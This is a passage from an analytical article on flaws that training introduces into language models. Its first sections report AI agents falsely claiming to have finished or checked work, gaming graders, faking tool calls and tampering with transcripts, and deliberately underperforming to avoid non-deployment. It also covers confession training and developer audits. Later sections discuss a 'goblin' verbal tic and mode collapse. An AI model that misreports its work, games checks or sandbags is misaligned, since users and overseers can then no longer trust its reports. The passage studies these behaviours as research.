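Agents also missed some defects in material they had read. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it had restated the faulty step correctly in its report, as if it had recognised a familiar argument and written down the version it expected. It also claimed to have checked the proof line by line. These claims may have been honest mistakes, but that explanation is much less plausible when an agent opens one file and reports reading 240.

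### Two explanations from training

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* offers two explanations but doesn't test either. The first is that the grader used in training couldn't tell finished work from work the agent only claimed to have finished. A grader that sees only the final message may score "I reviewed all 221 files" above "I reviewed 175 of the 221 files", even if both agents did the same work. Training would then penalise the honest report. The paper cites research by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which RLHF made models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more correct.

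In the second explanation, the grader may have had no flaws, but the training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported. A model that had learned to finish tasks would have earned the same rewards as one that had learned to say they were finished, and the two would behave differently only when users gave them longer work.

The two explanations predict different results if developers add longer and more tedious tasks to training but keep the same grader. If the grader can't see what the agent did, false claims should become more common, because the agent has more chances to be rewarded for them. If the grader was good and training merely lacked such tasks, false claims should become rarer. An audit could also distinguish between the explanations by comparing the rewards for two matched reports, one that admits a gap and one that hides it.

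Reinforcement learning often gives one score to a whole run, so if the run scores well, training reinforces any false sentence in the final report along with everything else. Letting the grader read the log would address this, but it creates an incentive to falsify the log. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation tried out ways to tamper with their transcripts because they expected the scorer to inspect them. The evaluation organisation METR later found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

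It's also possible that agents imitate the complete-sounding reports in their example answers. OverclaimBench doesn't compare base models with post-trained ones, so it can't separate the effects of imitation and reward. The contrastive-belief experiment by Højmark and colleagues gives better evidence for the role of reward, because a late o3 checkpoint's beliefs about its grader strongly affected whether it put finishing a task above keeping a promise.

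### Forecasts of an agent's own success

An agent has a harder time knowing whether code works than whether it opened a file. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can predict their own success. They had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software projects. A second copy of the same model estimated the probability of success before the work began, partway through, or after seeing the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). This copy could read files but couldn't run code. In another condition, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs in the patch before estimating.

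In the table, each estimate is followed by its AUROC for telling successes from failures (0.5 is chance). Most of the average estimates are calculated from the reported gaps between estimated and actual success.

| Model | Actual success | Before the work | Reviewing the patch | Looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70%, 0.62 | 73%, 0.58 | 61%, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%, 0.53 | 77%, 0.51 | 62%, 0.57 |
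| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%, 0.64 | 61%, 0.55 | 47%, 0.64 |

All three models were far too optimistic, and they barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. Reading the patch didn't improve their estimates. In one task, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because the name of a browser setting was uncertain. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible patch that turned out to fail.

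Asking the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates of success by roughly 12 to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell almost equally for patches that worked (11 points) and patches that didn't (12 points), so the prompt did not make it better at telling them apart. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates produced better calibration than the new prompt. For the other two models, estimates fell more for the failures (18 points against 5 for Gemini, 16 against 8 for Claude), so the prompt may have helped them detect real faults. But with only 22 to 35 successes per model, neither difference is statistically significant. In one case, Kaddour and colleagues' standard reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

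These models can also underestimate their chances of success partway through a task. Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter point, which is lower than its actual success rate. The estimate fell by 46 points on tasks that ended in success and 38 points on tasks that ended in failure, so the drop was little help in predicting the outcome. Once the patch was finished, a reviewer's average estimate was 61%. The estimates seem to depend on how finished the work looks, which is a poor guide to whether it will pass the tests.

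### False reports and missing self-knowledge

These forecasts look much more like a lack of self-knowledge than a cover-up, because the copy making the estimate hadn't done the work and had no mistakes of its own to hide. Favouritism towards a model's own patches doesn't explain the result. On a sample of 25 tasks, both models rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT-5.2-Codex by 23 points and Gemini by 19. An agent that says its code works when it doesn't may have been unable to tell.

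That excuse is weaker for claims about which files an agent read, since the answer is in the agent's own context. The agent could still lose track during a long session, and listing 519 files from memory isn't trivial. But many of the reports contain specific false statements that the agent could have left out, and GPT-5.6-terra's careful "enumerated and compiled" is a strange way to describe files it believed it had read. OverclaimBench lacks a neutral follow-up question about which files the agent opened, asked after both complete and incomplete runs. The researchers deliberately left this out to keep the tasks realistic, so they can't say how many of the agents would have admitted that they hadn't read every file.

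Asking the agent to check itself doesn't always produce an honest report. Greenblatt first gave Opus 4.5 written instructions to overcome its bias towards stopping early, and it often ignored them. He then added a checklist and a separate reviewer. When the reviewer found missing work, the agent sometimes cited time constraints that didn't exist. Finally, he made the software block the agent from exiting until it printed a sentence promising that it had completed the task and the checklist. The agent sometimes printed the sentence when it wasn't true. It may have done so just to exit, without deliberately lying, but the user still got a false statement. Measures that Greenblatt tailored to each issue resolved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of another, but made the work slower and more bloated.

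### Rewarding an admission of failure

OpenAI has tried to train its models not to report unfinished work as finished. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) says that reasoning models may learn to lie about finishing a task, or to sound too sure of an uncertain answer, because this can earn a high reward. To test for this, OpenAI removed the images from a benchmark of questions about charts. Its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. In a large set of conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, 4.8% of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 2.1% of GPT-5's.

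According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 attributes o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. For GPT-5, OpenAI added impossible tasks to the training and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do them. This is close to testing the cause by changing the reward and retraining, but GPT-5 also differs from o3 in many other ways, and OpenAI doesn't report a version of GPT-5 trained without the new tasks. GPT-5's improvement over o3 is therefore good evidence that the false claims can be corrected, but weaker evidence that this reward corrected them.

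This training also doesn't seem to have carried over to long reviews. The three GPT-5.6 models, which came out after the intervention, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs and explicitly claimed a full review in 48.4%. There is no o3 result on the same tasks for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat. An important difference is that nothing is missing in OverclaimBench. A model that has learned to recognise an impossible task can say that an image is missing or a tool is broken, but here an honest agent would have to say that it could have read the other 85 files and didn't.

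Other research suggests a similar gap between conversation and agent work. The OverclaimBench paper cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that models that had learned to exploit their rewards in programming tasks became misaligned more broadly. Ordinary RLHF safety training removed the misalignment in chat-like tests but not in agent tasks.

### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI has also tried rewarding honesty separately from the task. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking first answers as usual. After a further message requesting a confession, it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model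 that cheated can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that deceives the first grader may still find it easier to score by being honest with the second, which grades its confession. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes 10% of the time, while a trick fools the grader 50% of the time. The trick then earns more. Denying the trick in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time. But a model that admits the trick can point to the line of code where it used it, which a grader can easily check. If the grader accepts such a confession 90% of the time, confessing earns 0.9 points on average and denying earns 0.5.

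In one test, OpenAI trained a model with a deliberately weak grader. The model had to write texts whose sentences followed a set pattern of word counts, such as alternating between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that weren't 12 words long. As training went on, the grader became worse at detecting failures in the answers. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, in which it reported its own failures, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

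Across a range of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases on average. The share of violations that went unconfessed is higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those with no violation. If the model had broken instructions in half the cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations. Most of the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its mistake.

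Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training, and found evidence against the idea that the model confesses often because it has learned to confess to everything. Training made the model more likely to list a violation as a failed instruction when it had misbehaved, and less likely to say that it wasn't sure. It mostly denied the violation or didn't mention it when it hadn't misbehaved, and training changed this little. The apparent exception was a test in which the model is told that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. After training, it seemed to confess less often to failing on purpose. In most of these cases it admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out the reason.

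In these tests, the model could often accurately describe a failure that its answer had hidden, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of the hidden failures. Some of the accuracy may come from the format, because going through the instructions one by one is a check the model may not have done while answering. OpenAI trained the confessions on a small scale, and none of the published examples is a long file review. Confessions also report bad behaviour without preventing it, and a model may answer questions honestly without revealing a problem that nobody asked about.

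### False completion claims in the companies' own tests

Developers now test for these claims themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, reports that the model is markedly more honest in agent work than earlier models. In one test, a model gets a flawed dataset and faulty code, such as a program that records bad measurements as zero. Opus 4.8 was the first model that never passed on the resulting false numbers without comment. Opus 4.5, the subject of many of Greenblatt's complaints, had been especially prone to passing them on this way.

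The same card lists failures from ordinary use. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, the model falsely reported that it was monitoring pull requests and that it had checked which model produced a transcript. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes similar findings from Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with its later model Mythos 5, which skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

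The most striking improvement is in a test of how honestly a model summarises a coding session. The model gets a finished transcript that contains failures a user could easily miss, such as tests that didn't pass. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's system card, Claude Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

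In OverclaimBench, the same Fable 5 was misleading in 75% of its incomplete reviews. Both figures can be right because the tests differ. The summary test uses a transcript that someone else has prepared and that shows the failures, while in OverclaimBench the agent must notice what is missing from its own record and then admit that it did less than the user asked. In April, Greenblatt had suggested another reason for such gaps, arguing that companies improve the measures of alignment they have while users keep giving the models harder work. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the problems in his own work would be greatly reduced within a year, but that similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where even experts struggle to check the result.

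## A verbal habit traced to one reward: goblins in ChatGPT

In April 2026, OpenAI published an investigation that traced one of ChatGPT's habits, comparing things to goblins, to a particular reward. Counting a word is easier than deciding whether an agent's report is false, which helped OpenAI find the source. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes examples that users reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins" and "Brutal little goblin of a dynamic".

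*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs. Frequency alone doesn't identify a tic, because an answer about folklore may need to mention goblins many times. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but that most of its mentions of frogs were legitimate.

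### One personality with most of the goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to cover both. Since the launch, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

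The increase after GPT-5.4 was larger. By March 2026, according to Gizmodo, some users were complaining that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation". OpenAI found that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The system prompt for Nerdy described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who used playful language to undercut pretension. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published don't mention creatures.

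Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the relative rates:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response elsewhere. OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. That seems right, but the figure doesn't show that training was responsible. The model may mention goblins because its prompt tells it to be playful, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games.

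### What the reward favoured

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from the model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, outputs that mentioned them would score higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it used, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21 (16 out of 21). With 21 independent datasets, a result at least that high would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time, and with more datasets it would be rarer. The result would be weaker evidence if OpenAI had compared dozens of reward signals, since one might then stand out by luck. OpenAI also doesn't report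 how much higher the outputs with creatures scored.

The audit is good evidence that answers mentioning goblins tended to score higher, but weaker evidence that the word itself raised the scores. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues could separate the effect of the word from the effect of the playfulness, but OpenAI doesn't report using it.

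For explaining why the habit grew, though, the distinction hardly matters. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a trait can spread through training just by accompanying whatever the reward favours. For a trait that is visible in the text, the change in one training step is

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $T$ is the average level of the trait, $s$ is how much of it a given output has, and $\omega$ is the factor by which the step changes that output's probability. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Suppose 1% of a model's playful answers mention goblins, and a training step makes those answers 20% more likely on average. The share rises to 1.2%. After ten such steps it is about 6.2%, even if no point was ever awarded for a goblin.

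Soubki and colleagues showed this by training a small Qwen model on four-option arithmetic questions. Each question came with a user's hint, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, agreeing with the user was a good way to earn the reward, and the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When the training hints were right 25% of the time or less, no better than chance, wrong hints had almost no effect on its answers.

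The same equation implies that a trait can't grow if no output has it, so some playful answers must have mentioned goblins before the reward began to favour them. OpenAI doesn't explain why they did. Commenters on *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a LessWrong post written before OpenAI's explanation, pointed out that engineers have long blamed gremlins for mysterious faults and that an early Unix manual describes a gnome collecting the user's keystrokes. Elsewhere, someone suggested that the model had picked up the word from a blog post that called GPT-5 a "research goblin", but withdrew the idea after learning that people had noticed the goblins months before that post. Ordinary pretraining text seems the most likely source, though nobody has tested this.

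### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the creatures also appeared in other conversations. To find out why, it tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt present, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

Equal proportions can conceal very different amounts. If goblins went from 1% to 4% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.04% of other answers, both rates would have quadrupled, but most users would still rarely see one. (These numbers are invented, because OpenAI doesn't give the real ones.)

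The two rates rose together, which is strong evidence that something in training increased the habit in both settings. This pattern rules out the prompt as the whole explanation, but it doesn't quite show that the habit transferred from one setting to the other, because another reward in the same run might have favoured creatures whatever the prompt. The audit makes that explanation less likely, since the Nerdy reward was the one that stood out.

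Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when such a habit spreads by fine-tuning small open models on thousands of answers that all mentioned goblins. They used the same answers each time but changed the system prompt that came before them. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit appeared nearly as often under other prompts. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. When the training prompt was the opening line of Nerdy's prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the rest.

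Zhao and colleagues think that a model's default behaviour influences what it does under every prompt, so training that changes the default also changes behaviour under other prompts. To test this, they measured how far each training prompt moved the model's internal states from those under its default prompt. Across 15 prompts and four habits, the farther a prompt moved those states, the more the habit trained under it stayed confined to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama.

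On this theory, a habit learned under a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy's shouldn't have spread much to other prompts. OpenAI's result may conflict with this partly because the two groups measured spread differently. In one set of runs, a model trained under distinctive prompts mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under those prompts and 0.4% under others. Zhao and colleagues would count that habit as confined. But OpenAI reports relative increases, and 0.4% could be a large relative increase for a model that almost never mentioned goblins before.

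How far the habit spreads to other prompts also depends on the model's earlier training. In another set of runs, Zhao and colleagues first taught the model to mention goblins with no system prompt, which brought the rate under other prompts to 46.4%. Further goblin training under a distinctive prompt then raised it to 68.0%, although the same training had barely affected other prompts in a model without that history. ChatGPT may have had a similar history by GPT-5.4, because "goblin" had already become more common with GPT-5.1. But Zhao and colleagues used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so their runs only suggest how the Nerdy reward might have worked.

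### When a model's outputs become training data

OpenAI also attributes the spread to reusing a model's outputs as example answers for supervised fine-tuning. If a reward has made goblins common in those outputs, fine-tuning can teach a model to mention them even in conversations where the reward never applied, and some of the new mentions may become examples in turn. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

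Imitation alone shouldn't make the habit grow without limit, because a model that copies its examples faithfully will mention goblins about as often as they do. The rate will keep rising from one round to the next only if something keeps favouring goblins, such as a reward that scores playful answers higher or a filter that selects them as good examples. The loop is therefore better at preserving a rewarded habit and spreading it to new settings than at creating one.

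This helps explain why GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy conversations from the comparison. GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so its training examples already contained the earlier models' habit. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 was also trained on the Nerdy reward, so it's unclear how much of its habit came from imitating those examples and how much from being rewarded directly.

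### The remedies and the missing test

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and creature mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Based on the shares given earlier, goblin mentions across ChatGPT would have dropped by about 66% if the former Nerdy responses had switched to the average rate elsewhere. Retiring the personality removed a prompt that brought the habit out, but the model still had the habit.

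For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees testing it in Codex immediately noticed its references to goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo reported that the instruction appeared in a document OpenAI had posted on GitHub. OpenAI later published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

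*goblin mode 24 hours later* tried to provoke the habit with short questions, asked ten times per model. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 without a system prompt answered "giraffe" every time they were asked to name a creature beginning with G. Neither mentioned goblins when asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The author took this as evidence against RLHF as the cause and leaned towards the view that coding prompts sometimes bring the habit out.

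I'd give this little weight against OpenAI's account.

A one-word answer can't contain a playful metaphor, and ten attempts are too few to reliably detect a rare habit. If goblins appeared in 1% of answers, ten answers would contain none about 90% of the time. One commenter on the post asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour, told it that the goblins were welcome, and got them every other turn.

A more serious gap is that OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model from the same starting point with only the Nerdy reward changed. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what such a test can look like. Two AI judges with different preferences scored every output, and the researchers split the training reward into two parts:

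$$r = c + \alpha s$$

Here $c$ is the average of the two judges' scores and $s$ is half the difference between them. If the judges give 0.8 and 0.6, then $c$ is 0.7 and $s$ is 0.1. Setting $\alpha = 1$ restores the first judge's score of 0.8, while $\alpha = 0$ leaves only what the judges have in common. In both settings where the researchers tried this, training with $\alpha = 0$ still taught the model the required format but no longer passed on the first judge's preference. The removed part made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance.

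A similar experiment on the Nerdy reward would keep its preference for playful answers but remove any extra reward for mentioning creatures. If goblins then stopped spreading, both with and without the Nerdy prompt, that would be close to conclusive evidence that the reward caused the habit. OpenAI's fix changed the reward and the training examples together, so even if a later model never mentioned goblins, that wouldn't show which change had worked.

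Some outside commenters called the fix superficial. They argued that OpenAI's reinforcement learning is poorly understood, and that a much more capable system might prevent its developers from undoing a similar mistake. The criticism fits the Codex instruction, which hides the habit in one product, better than it fits removing the reward and filtering the data, which address the causes OpenAI identified. But those changes deal only with creatures, and another reward could be spreading a less noticeable habit. OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour, but doesn't report what else it has found with them. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout reinforcement learning, which might have caught this habit before launch.

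It is still unclear whether the habit has gone away. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked in April that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins", but there don't seem to be any published counts for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6.

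## Near-identical answers to open questions

A model can repeat whole ideas as well as single words like "goblin". When a question has many good answers, it may give nearly the same one every time. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, because the answers cluster around the mode, the most probable answer. When Jentzsch and Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT in 2023, more than 90% were the same 25 jokes.

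Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for this pattern in more than 70 models and reported 25 of them in detail. They sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings and near 0 for unrelated texts. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

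Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, though that is less surprising because they come from the same company.

### How alike different ideas look

Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will score as fairly similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers shared by Jiang and colleagues. They paired answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as metaphors comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them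 exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' original study, same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The models do repeat themselves, but less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

The time metaphors show why it helps to count ideas directly. Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings and described two clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to, and found rivers in 90.2% of the original answers and weaving in only 3.3%. Rivers also appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but mostly because it understated how much rivers dominated. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

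People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how often people would make that comparison if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but didn't use the results, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Surveys offer a cleaner human comparison. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, calculated the probability that two independent answers to the same question match:

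$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of answers that are $a$. They divided the model's value by the human value, so a ratio of 2 means the model has effectively half as many choices as people do. On three large social surveys, three of the four small assistants they tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they compared the structure of whole programs, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Some models therefore wrote more varied programs than people did, and a model can be too uniform on one task without being too uniform on all of them.

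### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters give such text a little extra credit, preference data will contain a typicality bias, a preference for familiar text over equally good but less familiar text. Zhang and colleagues use the base model's probability for an answer as a measure of how typical it is, and write the reward as

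$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real merit and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the ideal solution from the first section gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than 1, which makes likely answers even more likely. Suppose a model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 7. The ratio grows from 1.5 to $1.5^7$, or about 17, so the model now gives the two answers about 94% and 6% of the time. Without the bias, the split would have stayed at 60–40. The effect should be most visible in jokes and stories, where many answers are about equally good and the model's choice can depend on which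 is most typical.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B's base model to measure typicality, and at 0.65 using GLM 4.5's.

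These estimates don't fit the formula directly because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer. But for two answers of 100 tokens each, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 per token gives an exponent of 1.06, and the 60–40 split barely changes.

The bias could still have a large effect, because long answers usually differ in probability by much more than 60 to 40. In the HelpSteer pairs, an answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other was preferred about 59% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal solution would multiply the odds of the model giving that answer rather than the other by about 33.

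It's also unclear whether raters were responding to familiarity itself. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and the clearer answer may also be the more predictable one. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, but these comparisons didn't match the answers on correctness, and GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the datasets. Zhang and colleagues have shown that typical answers tend to be preferred and calculated how this could affect a model. They didn't train an assistant on preferences with the bias removed, so they haven't shown how much of the sameness it causes.

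### Asking for several answers at once

If training has only changed which answers a model favours, a different prompt might get the model to give the others. Zhang and colleagues tested this with verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and a probability for each. For poems, stories and jokes, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time.

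One request was for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three examples written with an ordinary prompt, a woman named Elara vanished and left her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story was about an email from an old friend, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

The most useful evidence about the cause comes from Zhang and colleagues, who measured the variety of Tülu 3 70B's poems as 100% minus their average similarity. The base model scored 45.4%. After preference training with DPO, the model scored 10.8% when asked for one poem at a time and about 30% with verbalized sampling, roughly two thirds of the base level. The two prompts used the same weights, so a lack of ability can't explain most of the sameness.

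The probabilities may not be what makes verbalized sampling work. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, jokes requested one at a time averaged 1.83, five requested together averaged 2.93, and five requested with probabilities averaged 3.01. For poems and stories, though, adding probabilities made more difference than requesting several at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage of the possible answers was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities.

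The prompt may work simply because a model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that the most typical response to a request for a *distribution* of answers resembles what the base model learned from its training text. They have some evidence. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, its averaged probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. Under either explanation, the prompt's success doesn't show that typicality bias caused the collapse, since the prompt might also restore variety lost for another reason.

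It is less clear whether rewording a request for a single answer helps. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts that asked for originality or told the model to avoid what most language models would write. With the strongest of these prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

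*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studied names such as Elara and Elias in 44,782 stories from 20 models, and found that banning the common names led the models to repeat other ones. A better method, which cut repetition by 89%, had the model write the story with blanks for the names, then propose several sets of names with probabilities. Adding a record of names used in earlier stories brought the reduction to 95%, and the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. A model that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones can't keep such a record by itself.

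### Imitation narrows the answers first

Tülu 3's poems also pose a problem for the typicality account. Their variety fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 10.8% after DPO. About 71% of the total loss therefore came before any preference training. DPO still removed about half of the remaining variety, so preferences may well have contributed.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows three versions of OLMo 3 7B trained from the same base model. Think learns to reason before answering, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming and stories. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety of meaning in the answers, as a percentage of the base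 model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think's fine-tuning examples came from only two models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's supervised stage started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the variety that model had lost. This suggests that the choice of examples matters more than imitation itself, although the two sets also differed in other ways, such as whether they included written-out reasoning. As with sycophancy, the rewards used to train the models that wrote the examples may also have contributed to the loss of variety.

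RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to remove much variety. But its training didn't reward good stories, and its stories beat the base model's only about half the time. The final Think and Instruct models won more than 97% of these comparisons but lost 63% of the variety. A developer might reasonably accept some of that loss in exchange for better stories.

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the decline in variety remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so most of the narrowing there was among good answers.

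Karouzos and colleagues found that variety didn't return when they made the Think models answer without reasoning. They conclude that changing how people use a model can't solve the problem by itself. They didn't ask the models for several answers at once, so this result doesn't conflict with the partial recovery in Tülu 3.

According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring tales about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

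Imitation can also make a model more varied. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on real survey answers and on programs written by people. As they added examples, the models' repetition moved towards the human level, including in models that had started out too varied. They also prove that

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

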